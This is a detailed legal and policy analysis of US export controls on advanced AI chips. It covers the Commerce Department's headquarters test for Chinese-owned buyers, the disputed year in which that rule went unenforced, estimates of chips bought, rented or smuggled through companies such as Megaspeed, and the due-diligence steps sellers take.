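In the guidance, BIS refers to Country Group D:5 and Macau and never uses the word "China", so the guidance applies equally to a company headquartered in Russia or Iran. BIS also names no companies or chips, and journalists added the chip models that appeared in news coverage. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, an early version of the agency's story, listed Nvidia's Rubin and Blackwell processors and AMD's MI350X, while the fuller version by Freifeld and Potkin gave only Blackwell as an example.

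The guidance did not change the text of the EAR or give an effective date, which is consistent with BIS's view that nothing had changed. A seller reading § 742.6 would still have needed the guidance to know which buyers BIS meant to enforce it against. BIS also set no new penalty and did not say whether it was investigating anyone.

The May 29 paper had described two routes, and BIS responded to only one. The guidance does not cover foundries or what they must check before making an advanced chip for a customer who may be acting for a Chinese company. It also does not cover renting, so selling Blackwell servers to a Malaysian-owned company that rents them to customers in Beijing stayed under the non-enforcement policy.

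## Were license-free sales to Chinese subsidiaries ever legal?

License-free sales to Chinese subsidiaries were probably illegal under the text of the regulations, because a license requirement that covered them stayed in the EAR for the whole disputed year. But BIS had publicly told its officials not to enforce the rule that contained the requirement, and had made no exception for Chinese-owned buyers. A server maker that sold Blackwell servers without a license to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in late 2025 probably broke the rules, but BIS would have trouble penalizing it.

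### Who thinks what

An unnamed BIS official told Hawkins that the loophole never existed, and that any company that shipped AI chips to Chinese firms without a license violated export controls, even before May 31, 2026. Some Trump officials and export control practitioners disagree, but have said so only in private. They say the license requirement began on May 31, when BIS stated its position, which would make the earlier sales legal.

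Two former officials have made similar arguments under their own names. McGuire wrote on social media that Sunday that the loophole had allowed overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies to buy Blackwell chips without a license, Freifeld and Potkin report. Saif Khan, who worked on the AI Diffusion Rule and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that by not enforcing the diffusion rule, BIS had arguably nullified the foundry rule, which legally depends on it. Khan was talking about foundries, but his reasoning also applies to server makers, because anything that depends on a license requirement has no effect if BIS stops enforcing that requirement.

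Others think the sales were illegal but that BIS had stopped policing them. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, takes roughly this view in FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). He writes that Commerce "partially suspended" the controls, creating a loophole, but he also calls the sales illicit and wants the department to start revoking Chinese firms' access to the chips. These claims are consistent only if companies must still obey a rule that the government has said it won't enforce.

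Nvidia denies that the question mattered in practice. A spokesperson dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said it was "not a live issue for our ecosystem". That is a claim about how Nvidia's partners behaved, not about what the law allowed. Another Nvidia official told Hawkins that the company knew of the legal interpretation.

Most of the law firms that wrote about the guidance accepted BIS's account. Greenberg Traurig says the non-enforcement policy did not change any license requirement from before 2025, but that confusion about the policy may have led companies to break the rules by accident. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as having "reminded" exporters of the requirement. The trade lawyers in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) also saw the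 guidance as a clarification more than a new curb. But these firms wrote after BIS had given its answer, and lawyers advising exporters have little to gain from telling them the agency is wrong.

### Declining to enforce a rule does not repeal it

In January 2026, Commerce told GAO that the AI Diffusion Rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS finished rescinding it, and that the May 2025 announcement merely informed the public how BIS meant to use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed in its May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the rule was still legally in effect, but did not accept that the announcement was only about internal discretion.

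GAO's earlier decision on student loans shows the difference. When borrowers had to resume payments, the Education Department gave them a twelve-month "on-ramp", during which it would not treat missed payments as defaults or send the debts to collections. GAO found that borrowers' obligations had not changed, because they still owed the money and interest kept building up. If the BIS announcement had worked the same way, the server maker would still have needed a license in late 2025 but would have faced no penalty for lacking one.

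GAO decided that the announcement went further and set aside the whole rule for every company the rule covered, so that the rights and obligations in it "no longer function in practice". GAO listed § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) among the requirements Commerce had suspended. Nineteen days later, BIS said it was still enforcing that paragraph against Chinese-headquartered buyers.

GAO was ruling on whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress, not on who could buy chips in Malaysia. But its lawyers had studied the announcement closely, along with Commerce's legal arguments, and they understood it as a blanket policy. Their account of those arguments mentions no exception for Chinese-owned buyers.

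The same decision also hurts sellers, because it means BIS had to send the announcement to Congress before the non-enforcement policy could take effect, and BIS had not done so. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concludes that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in force "without a legally valid action to exempt compliance". By that reasoning, the server maker needed a license for its Chinese-owned customer and would have needed one for a Malaysian bank too.

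Pillsbury adds that companies arguably relied on the press release, but that the government has five years to bring a case. A sale from late 2025 could be penalized until late 2030, almost two years after the current presidential term ends. A later administration might see little reason to honor the current one's policy.

### Did sellers have fair notice?

Under American law, an agency generally can't penalize a company for breaking a rule if the company had no fair warning of what the rule required. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own rule on toxic chemicals but threw out the fine because the company could not have worked out that reading in advance. A court could likewise agree that the license requirement survived May 2025 but refuse to uphold a BIS penalty for a sale made that year.

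BIS replies that the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so sellers had known about it since 2023. This is somewhat persuasive, because a careful server maker had been checking for Chinese parent companies for more than a year before the rule appeared, and nothing the administration said in May 2025 suggested that it had become more open to sales to Chinese buyers. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025) collected lawyers' reactions at the time. Gibson Dunn expected the administration to "continue an aggressive approach towards China-related export controls", and Hughes Hubbard thought BIS might be preparing for future enforcement. A seller who had read that advice had good reason to ask BIS before shipping.

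But a seller can't work out which paragraphs still apply from an expectation of toughness. The reply would be much stronger if BIS had said between May 13, 2025 and May 31, 2026 that the headquarters test for ".a" chips was still in force, but it does not seem to have published anything that plainly said so. For the history of the requirement, the guidance links to the 2023 rule, the May 2025 announcement and the text of the regulations. It cites no statement from the year between the announcement and the guidance.

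Two documents come close. The first is the policy statement on AI training that BIS (2025) issued on the same day as the announcement. It names ".a" chips and companies headquartered in D:5 countries, but it requires a license only if the seller knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for training models that could support such uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A server maker could have concluded that supplying an ordinary Chinese internet company abroad had become legal, though risky.

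*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on H200 chips, gives BIS's position a little more support. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China and Macau, and BIS probably wouldn't keep a policy for applications that nobody had to file. Still, a seller would have had to infer a duty to apply from a passage about how BIS decides applications, in a rule whose summary describes it as covering exports to China and Macau.

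The companies that kept applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia may have known more than other companies about whether BIS still required them. BIS can return an application without a decision if the sale needs no license. If it approved or refused these applications instead, the applicants learned that BIS considered the requirement still in force, and they could hardly claim later that they had no warning. Hawkins does not report what BIS did with the applications.

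BIS's argument that the requirement is old also has a problem. In the guidance, BIS relies on the January 2025 version, which, as Hogan Lovells notes, dropped the "knowledge" condition. BIS says the non-enforcement policy suspended whatever was new in the AI Diffusion Rule. By that reasoning, the policy should have suspended liability without knowledge, which was new.

Baker McKenzie avoids this difficulty by treating non-enforcement as effectively a return to the 2023 control, which would restore the knowledge condition. That is probably the fairest reading for sellers, but it isn't what BIS wrote. The guidance cites § 742.6, and the older section no longer contained any text about ".a" chips. For a seller who didn't know that its customer had a Chinese parent, the choice between these readings could decide the case.

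BIS made its account harder to follow in November 2026, when it formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". According to the guidance, BIS had been enforcing one paragraph of it against Chinese-headquartered buyers all along. BIS presumably regards that paragraph's requirement as part of the 2023 controls, regardless of where it appears in the regulations. Also in November 2026, Morrison Foerster still described a lack of clarity since May 2025 about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid when they restated or reinforced older BIS guidance.

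### Is the relief for data centers an admission?

McGuire reads the sentence that lets data center operators keep using their chips as an admission by BIS. BIS could be admitting that Chinese subsidiaries had received chips without licenses, or that those deliveries were legal. The sentence supports these two claims to very different degrees.

The relief suggests that BIS thought unlicensed deliveries might have happened, and Burnham draws a similar inference. But it is poor evidence that the deliveries were legal. The relief protects operators from General Prohibition Ten, and legal sales would have involved no violation to trigger that prohibition.

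BIS wrote that operators need not stop "because of this guidance", a phrase that fits McGuire's account and BIS's about equally well. It favors McGuire because it seems to imply that the guidance changed the operators' position. If the sales had been illegal all along, the trouble would have started when the servers arrived. But General Prohibition Ten depends on what the operator knows, and some operators would have first learned of a possible violation from the guidance, so it could have changed their position even if the sales were always illegal.

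The sentence was probably a precaution. BIS seems to have prepared the guidance quickly and may not have known who had bought what. It had reason to prevent sudden shutdowns whether there were many unlicensed servers or none.

### Why Nvidia and AMD stood apart

BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by informing it directly, without changing the published rules. It did this to Nvidia in April 2025 over the H20. NVIDIA (2025) reports that, as a result, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter.

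The notice that matters for Chinese subsidiaries is apparently separate from the one about the H20. An Nvidia official told Freifeld and Potkin that the May 2026 guidance changed nothing for the company, because Commerce had already "clearly imposed" a license requirement on it in a letter. A requirement imposed by letter doesn't depend on § 742.6, so it would have remained in force even if BIS had dropped the whole AI Diffusion Rule. AMD did not respond to either news organization, and Hawkins does not say whether the separate controls on AMD also came in a letter.

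But a letter binds only the company that receives it. Suppose Nvidia sells processors to a Taiwanese-owned server builder. The builder is not Chinese, so the restriction on Nvidia's Chinese customers doesn't block the sale. The builder then sells the servers in its own name, and unless it has received its own letter, only the published rules restrict whom it can sell to. The dispute therefore covered the normal way of selling the chips, which is through server builders.

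The answer still matters to Nvidia. In a June 1, 2026 letter to the company, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren noted that a company can violate the EAR by causing or aiding someone else's violation. Warren was writing about smuggling into China, but the principle applies to other violations too. If Nvidia had supplied a builder while knowing that the servers would go to a Chinese subsidiary without a license, its liability would depend on whether the builder's sale was illegal. There is no public evidence that Nvidia did this.

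### The alleged advisory opinion

When the BIS official denied that the agency had issued the advisory opinion alleged in the May 29 paper, Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication. The official said the agency was reviewing its records. So in early June, BIS had not ruled out having confirmed the loophole in a letter or email.

No such document appears to have become public. If one did, the company that received it could show that it had asked the regulator and followed the answer, which is about as good a defense as a seller could have. Other sellers could not claim to have relied on a document they never saw, but they could use it as evidence that someone at BIS had read the policy as they did.

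### What guidance can and cannot do

Guidance has no legal force of its own. BIS can use it to explain how it reads a regulation and when it intends to enforce one, but only a statute, a regulation or an individual notice like Nvidia's can require a license. The guidance therefore could not create a license requirement for the Malaysian sale on May 31, 2026. It added only a warning if § 742.6 already required a license the day before.

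This makes it sound odd to say, as some Trump officials did, that the requirement took effect when the guidance appeared. Their view makes more sense as a claim about enforcement. BIS suspended the requirement for everyone with a press release, then ended the suspension for Chinese-headquartered buyers with another notice a year later. An agency can generally resume enforcement the same way it suspended it. From May 31, 2026, sellers had both clear warning and a written regulation, so there is much less room to argue about sales after that date.

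BIS could instead have amended the regulation quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the normal duty to publish a proposal and take comments before making a rule. The Act also bars the usual kind of lawsuit against a federal agency's decisions, so a company that disagreed with the guidance could not easily have challenged it in court. The company would probably have had to wait for BIS to accuse it of a violation.

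### No case has tested the question

As of early December 2026, no public penalty, self-disclosure or court ruling appears to have addressed the disputed sales. Hawkins reported in June that Trump officials were looking into whether companies had used the gap to supply Chinese firms in places like Singapore or Malaysia. In its June 17 follow-up, BIS answered only a question about which products the guidance covers. BIS doesn't normally publish self-disclosures, so a seller may have reported itself privately.

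The government's other chip cases concern different conduct. The prosecutions that Warren listed all allege diversion to China itself. They include one over exports and attempted exports of $160 million in H100 and H200 chips and another over $510 million in servers. Prosecutors also alleged diversion to China in a later case, when they charged the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In June the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over exports to Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Nobody disputes that a seller needed a license to send ".a" chips to China, so none of these cases settles whether a seller needed one to send them to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia.

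The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, looks more relevant because it concerns a buyer outside China. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement in November that the criminal investigation was still open. But Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, when the headquarters test was plainly in force, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, within weeks of the non-enforcement announcement. Even if prosecutors bring charges, they may be able to rely on earlier conduct and avoid the disputed year.

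Prosecutors would have another reason to avoid it. A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act requires a willful violation, which would be very hard to prove against a seller when some administration officials read the rules the same way. BIS doesn't have to prove willfulness to impose a civil penalty, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties for export violations have been rising while the government has cut back on training and outreach. A civil case is therefore more likely to test the question. The seller could cite BIS's own press release in its defense, although the text of § 742.6 supports BIS.

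## How many chips did Chinese subsidiaries buy?

Nobody appears to have published an official count of the advanced chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought between May 13, 2025 and May 31, 2026, when it was unclear whether sellers needed a license. The only public estimate, from one unnamed person in the chip industry, is in the hundreds of thousands. Reporters have found Chinese companies using thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, but in the best-documented cases the companies rented them. No public source seems to name a Chinese subsidiary that bought Blackwell servers without a license during that period.

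### Why there is no official count

BIS's licensing records don't show how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought, because they don't include sellers who never applied for a license. American export filings wouldn't include most of the sales either, since servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia don't pass through the United States.

Customs records in Asia cover such shipments, but they generally identify the importer and not its ultimate parent, which the headquarters test depends on. Malaysia's records may be the most useful. Its trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, Fortune (2025) reported. If Malaysian officials did this for the whole disputed year, someone could look up each importer's owners and count the chips that went to Chinese subsidiaries. Server makers' accounts are less promising, since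 companies usually break down revenue by region and not by who owns the customer.

At a hearing on July 14, 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga questioned Kessler of BIS about the guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they already had, according to Legis1. Three days later, Senator Warren wrote to Kessler asking for every advisory opinion or other written message that told a company whether it needed a license to ship AI chips to Chinese-headquartered customers (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Those documents would help show which sellers thought the sales were legal, but she did not ask how many chips the subsidiaries had bought.

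### The estimate of hundreds of thousands

Freifeld and Potkin reported on May 31 that it was unclear how many chips had been exported during the year, but gave an estimate from one source "with deep supply-chain knowledge". They did not break the estimate down by company, country or chip model, or explain how the source arrived at it. A day later, TrendForce's *U.S. Moves to Block AI Chip Exports to Overseas Chinese Units* (2026) summarized the story and attributed the estimate to "sources", so someone who saw both articles could easily think that several people had confirmed it.

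A person who sees server orders could be well placed to know. But they might have counted every Blackwell chip that Chinese companies use abroad, including chips they don't own, which would give a much larger number.

McGuire said that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale", but gave no number. Burnham, writing for FDD, called the breach "likely significant" and noted that purchase orders to Southeast Asia had surged over the past year. The surge is weak evidence, because data center construction was booming there and other companies were buying chips for it too.

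The evidence against such sales isn't strong either. Hawkins, who had sources inside the administration, wrote five days after the guidance that it was unclear whether any had occurred. Nvidia has an interest in denying that its partners used the loophole and may not know about every sale they make, but the license applications for Alibaba in Malaysia fit its account. The applications suggest that a large Chinese company wanted its own Nvidia hardware abroad, and that at least some sellers thought they needed a license.

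Chinese companies could also rent chips, which is another reason to doubt that their subsidiaries bought a very large number. A Chinese company that could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia had less reason to look for a server maker willing to risk relying on BIS's press release, though owning the hardware can be cheaper over several years and gives the company more control.

### Bought, rented or smuggled

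Reporters have also used "hundreds of thousands" to describe smuggled chips, which are a separate matter from the subsidiaries' purchases. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* cited experts who estimated that Chinese smuggling networks had moved perhaps that many chips into China.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, has the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a single Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips.

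Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the amount each seemed to sell. Both methods involve a lot of guesswork. For example, Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion had been detected. The estimate excludes chips that stay in other countries, even if Chinese customers use them, so it would overlap with subsidiary purchases only if a subsidiary bought chips abroad and then moved them to China.

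Licensed sales are also separate. In March, the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule on H200s could allow exports of up to one million chips to China. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licenses, according to FDD (2026).

The reports about named Chinese companies using Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia mostly concern rentals. According to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, got access to B200 chips through a Malaysian cloud provider. The Decoder notes that those chips stay in Malaysia, whereas the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was reportedly using thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centers in Southeast Asia.

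The case of INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, shows how easily people confuse the routes. The Wall Street Journal traced 32 server racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia to Aivres, a server maker in California, and then to an Indonesian company. PC Gamer summarized this as chips that "made their way to China". But INF Tech rents the computing power from the Indonesian company, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. If Aivres had instead sold the racks to an INF Tech subsidiary in Jakarta, the sale would have been the kind of purchase at issue.

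| Figure | Number of chips | How Chinese users got them | A subsidiary purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freifeld and Potkin's industry source | Hundreds of thousands | Bought, if the source excluded rentals | Yes, if correct |
| Epoch AI, through 2025 | About 466,000 | Smuggled into China | No |
| IFP, under the H200 rule | Up to 1 million | Bought with licenses, for use in China | No |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | About 2,300 | Rented | No |
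| Megaspeed's imports, 2023 to November 2025 | At least 136,000 | Disputed | Unclear |

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the hardest case to classify. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion in imports from 2022 to 2025. In a November 11 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators cited The New York Times and put the figure at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024. They also wrote that the Justice Department was reportedly investigating Megaspeed for diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and the Departments of Commerce and Justice referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

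Whether Megaspeed's purchases count depends first on who owns it. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that its parent is Swiftdata, another Singaporean company. The senators name 7Road Holdings, a Chinese games company, as a former parent. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, but ties are not enough under the headquarters test. All of Megaspeed's purchases count if a company in China secretly controls it, but none do if Swiftdata is really the ultimate parent and is run from Singapore, because Megaspeed was then not a Chinese subsidiary.

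Even then, many of Megaspeed's purchases came before May 13, 2025, too early to count. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June, a month after Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records.

Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed records from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest deals. One large order falls in the disputed year. In July 2025, two months after the non-enforcement announcement, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded ordering 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips from the server maker Aivres for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, a module is almost certainly a full rack of 72 chips, which makes the order about 18,000 chips. To count this as a Chinese subsidiary's order, the only missing fact is whether Megaspeed is Chinese-owned. Reuters could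 not establish whether Aivres delivered the racks or whether anyone got a license.

Alibaba's role further complicates the Megaspeed case. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June. Megaspeed started importing Nvidia chips within a week, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit on rented computing power, and that such deposits are standard for small cloud companies that need a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

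The later records suggest that Megaspeed bought particular machines for Alibaba. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and Apex signed an agreement for 2,248 computing modules. Another agreement gave Apex an extra 44,820 petaflops of computing power by February 28, 2026. That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 racks in the July order, which is Nvidia's rating for one rack in dense 16-bit calculation. The matching numbers are circumstantial evidence, but they are unlikely to be a coincidence.

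Apex also seems to have deposited roughly the full price of some of the hardware. The records list refundable deposits in March 2025 of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both are about $3.45 million per unit, slightly more than Speedmatrix agreed to pay for each GB300 rack. If every unit was a full rack and the two entries don't overlap, they cover about 76,000 chips. But Reuters warns that its $13.3 billion total for all the records includes amendments and overlapping deals, so the actual number of chips could be much lower.

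A customer that provides the money for the machines and reserves them for three years is, in economic terms, close to being their buyer. Legally, it is still renting if the cloud company owns and runs them, and *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Apex's deal this way. Liang reports that Speedmatrix had pledged specified IT and network equipment to Apex as security, which gave Apex some claim on it. If Apex had ever taken possession of restricted servers under that pledge, the transfer would have needed its own license.

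The US government added Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, citing the risk of diversion. Alibaba denied smuggling, saying Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips, but its reply didn't address whether Megaspeed was buying hardware on Alibaba's behalf.

Some of Megaspeed's chips may have gone to China. A Bloomberg investigation, quoted by Epoch AI, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had located the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 or so as possibly smuggled, but allows that none may have reached China. Investigators may find that Megaspeed's chips were a mix of subsidiary purchases, rentals and smuggled goods.

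### How much is "hundreds of thousands"?

Megaspeed's records also show a recent price for Blackwell hardware. The July order averaged about $45,000 per chip, or $52,000 when another $136 million of associated components is included. At those prices, 100,000 chips would have cost about $5 billion, roughly as much as all of Megaspeed's imports.

Server makers generally rate a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at about 130 kilowatts, excluding the data center's cooling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in roughly the chip's first four quarters of production. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the total is about three million chips as counted here. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had AI computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025.

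| | 100,000 Blackwell chips | 500,000 Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | About 1,400 | About 6,900 |
| Cost | $4.5 billion to $5.2 billion | $22 billion to $26 billion |
| Power | About 180 megawatts | About 900 megawatts |
| Share of a year's Blackwell output | About 3% | About 17% |
| Share of world AI computing power, end of 2025 | About 1% | About 6% |

The output shares are probably too high for the disputed year, because Nvidia was increasing production throughout it. Nvidia could therefore have made enough chips for even the larger figure without an obvious shortage elsewhere. Finding data center space for them would have been harder. Megaspeed's records include an $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia over seven years. Housing the chips would take about two sites of that size for the smaller figure and more than nine for the larger.

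Half a million Blackwell chips would also have about as much computing power as 1.25 million H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, China had legally imported or made about that much computing power by the end of 2025. Subsidiaries would have had to buy about five times as much hardware in a year as Megaspeed imported in its whole history. Reporters identified Megaspeed largely from customs and corporate records, so they seem unlikely to have entirely missed purchases on that scale.

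Taken literally, the industry source's estimate of "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000 chips, which would have cost about $10 billion. Many subsidiaries buying from several server makers in several countries could have bought that many without any one of them attracting much attention. But the public evidence fits a total in the tens of thousands at least as well, and it doesn't rule out one close to zero. The estimate would be easier to believe if it included rented chips, but then most of the chips it counted would fall outside the loophole.

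## What must sellers and data centers do under the headquarters test?

Before shipping an AI server, a seller must find out where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. If the headquarters is in China, Macau or another D:5 country, the seller needs a license that BIS will probably refuse, so it usually has to turn down the order. Data centers that already have such servers may keep running them for now, but BIS has left the terms vague.

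### From order to decision

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker gets an order for 50 racks of Blackwell chips from a new customer, a company in Kuala Lumpur. The server maker first has to classify the racks, which is easy here because a server containing a ".a" chip needs the same license as the chip.

The server maker then has to establish who the racks are for. The company placing the order may be a reseller or a freight forwarder, and Greenberg Traurig advises exporters to check the headquarters and ultimate parent of the end user as well as the immediate customer. A distributor has to make the same check each time it sells from stock, since a resale inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer.

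The server maker next has to trace the buyer's ownership to the last company in the chain. For example, Malaysia's company register might show that the buyer belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to another in the British Virgin Islands. The law firm Crowell & Moring recommends also identifying the ultimate beneficial owners, the people who own or control the last company. This goes further than the wording of the headquarters test, which mentions only a parent company, but it may expose a Chinese company hiding behind someone else's name.

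Where the ultimate parent company is registered doesn't determine where it is headquartered. Alibaba's listed parent, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou, so its subsidiaries count as Chinese wherever they are.

If the parent is Chinese, the server maker checks whether a license exception applies, and almost certainly none will. Advanced Compute Manufacturing is the exception most useful to server makers, and Faegre Drinker (2025) describes it as covering chips sent for development, production or storage. It can help a non-Chinese factory get the chips it builds into servers, but it doesn't allow anyone to deliver the finished servers to a Chinese subsidiary's data center. BIS kept this exception in November 2026 when it removed several others, according to Morrison Foerster.

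The seller can then either apply for a license through BIS's online system or refuse the order. BIS estimates that the application form takes about 30 minutes, presumably not counting the ownership research.

A server maker can do all of this and still break the rules if the customer lied, because the version of the test that BIS relied on in the guidance has no "knowledge" condition. But careful checks make this less likely, and BIS counts a good compliance program in a company's favor when it sets a penalty.

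### Where is a company headquartered, and who is its parent?

When BIS issued the guidance, the EAR's general list of definitions included neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent company", so sellers have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The closest thing to an authority on what "headquartered" means may be *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), in which the US Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct and control it. The Court added that an office used only for board meetings would not count. The case was about which courts could hear a lawsuit, so BIS doesn't have to follow it. Accountants generally use "ultimate parent company" to mean the company at the top of a group that controls the rest. A company usually controls another by holding a majority of its votes, but it can have control with fewer.

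The headquarters test has no ownership percentage, so a seller can't safely assume that a 49% Chinese stake is harmless. BIS did use a percentage in its Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed companies, alone or together, own at least 50%. International Trade Insights (2025) reports that BIS suspended that rule from November 10, 2025 through November 9, 2026, as part of a trade deal with China.

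The following cases show how much this matters. They all concern ".a" servers sold between May 31 and November 19, 2026.

A seller clearly needs a license to sell AI chips to a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, even if the subsidiary has its own management, has never sent a chip to China and serves only Malaysian customers. The test depends on where the parent is headquartered. What the subsidiary does with the chips can only affect whether BIS grants the license.

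The test is harder to apply to a joint venture with a Chinese minority shareholder. If a Malaysian company owns 70% and a Chinese one 30%, the natural reading is that the Malaysian company is the parent and the seller needs no license. That becomes less certain if the Chinese company appoints most of the directors, or if the other 70% is split among ten investors who never vote together. An evenly split venture is also uncertain, because the answer may depend on whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, a question Baker McKenzie raised. Even if the venture passes the test, it can't hand the servers to its Chinese shareholder without a license.

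The third company was founded in Shenzhen and has moved its headquarters to Singapore. The test does not depend on where a company was founded, what passport its founder holds or where its engineers work. If the move is real and the business has no Chinese parent company, the seller probably doesn't need a license. This seems true even if the main shareholder is a Chinese citizen, because a person is not a parent company.

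But if the original Shenzhen company still owns the Singaporean one, the seller needs a license. It probably also needs one if the chief executive and finance chief still run the business from Shenzhen and the Singapore office is little more than an address. Between these extremes, the seller has to judge how much of the management has moved, and BIS may later disagree. Of the three cases, this is where a seller could most easily make an honest mistake.

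A seller that can't tell whether it needs a license may ask BIS for a written advisory opinion. It can also apply for a license and see whether BIS returns the application as unnecessary.

Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license for ".a" chips going to Malaysia or Singapore unless the buyer is American-owned, so the seller now needs one in all three cases unless an exception applies. The distinctions above still determine whether a seller needs a license in countries such as Canada or Japan. BIS also told sellers that month to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau when they check for data centers renting computing power to Chinese companies. A seller therefore has to find the 30% shareholder even if it isn't the parent.

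### The warning signs of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, the same day as the non-enforcement policy, BIS issued guidance on smuggling that covers how sellers should check their customers. The guidance, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven warning signs.

| Subject | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The seller can't tell where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, or the customer won't say |
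| Buying history | The customer first received advanced chips after October 2022, or received far more of them after that date |
| Public presence | The company is barely visible online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others |
| Address | The address is a home (for an order too large for personal use), a virtual office or a shipping company, or it is close to that of a blacklisted company |
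| Delivery | Nobody will say where the chips will be installed, or the recipient is a freight forwarder, a bank or another business with no use for them |
| Location | The purchaser's address is in a country that already requires a license |
| Data center | It can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers |
| Cloud customers | A company renting out computing power can't confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China |

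A warning sign is a reason to ask more questions, and a seller that gets satisfactory answers may go ahead. It would have to work that way, because the signs about buying history apply to a large share of honest customers. BIS first restricted the chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of today's AI cloud companies bought few or no advanced chips before then. The website sign is more useful, especially for the company that moved to Singapore. If its English pages list the headquarters as Singapore and its Chinese pages list it as Shenzhen, the seller has a good reason to stop.

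BIS also recommended some checks, mainly for new customers and cloud providers outside a group of countries made up mostly of US allies. Sellers should look up when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, consider whether its business fits the order, and get a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. BIS suggested that customers also say whether they will use the chips themselves, hold them in stock, rent out the computing power or resell the chips, and if they will resell them, to whom.

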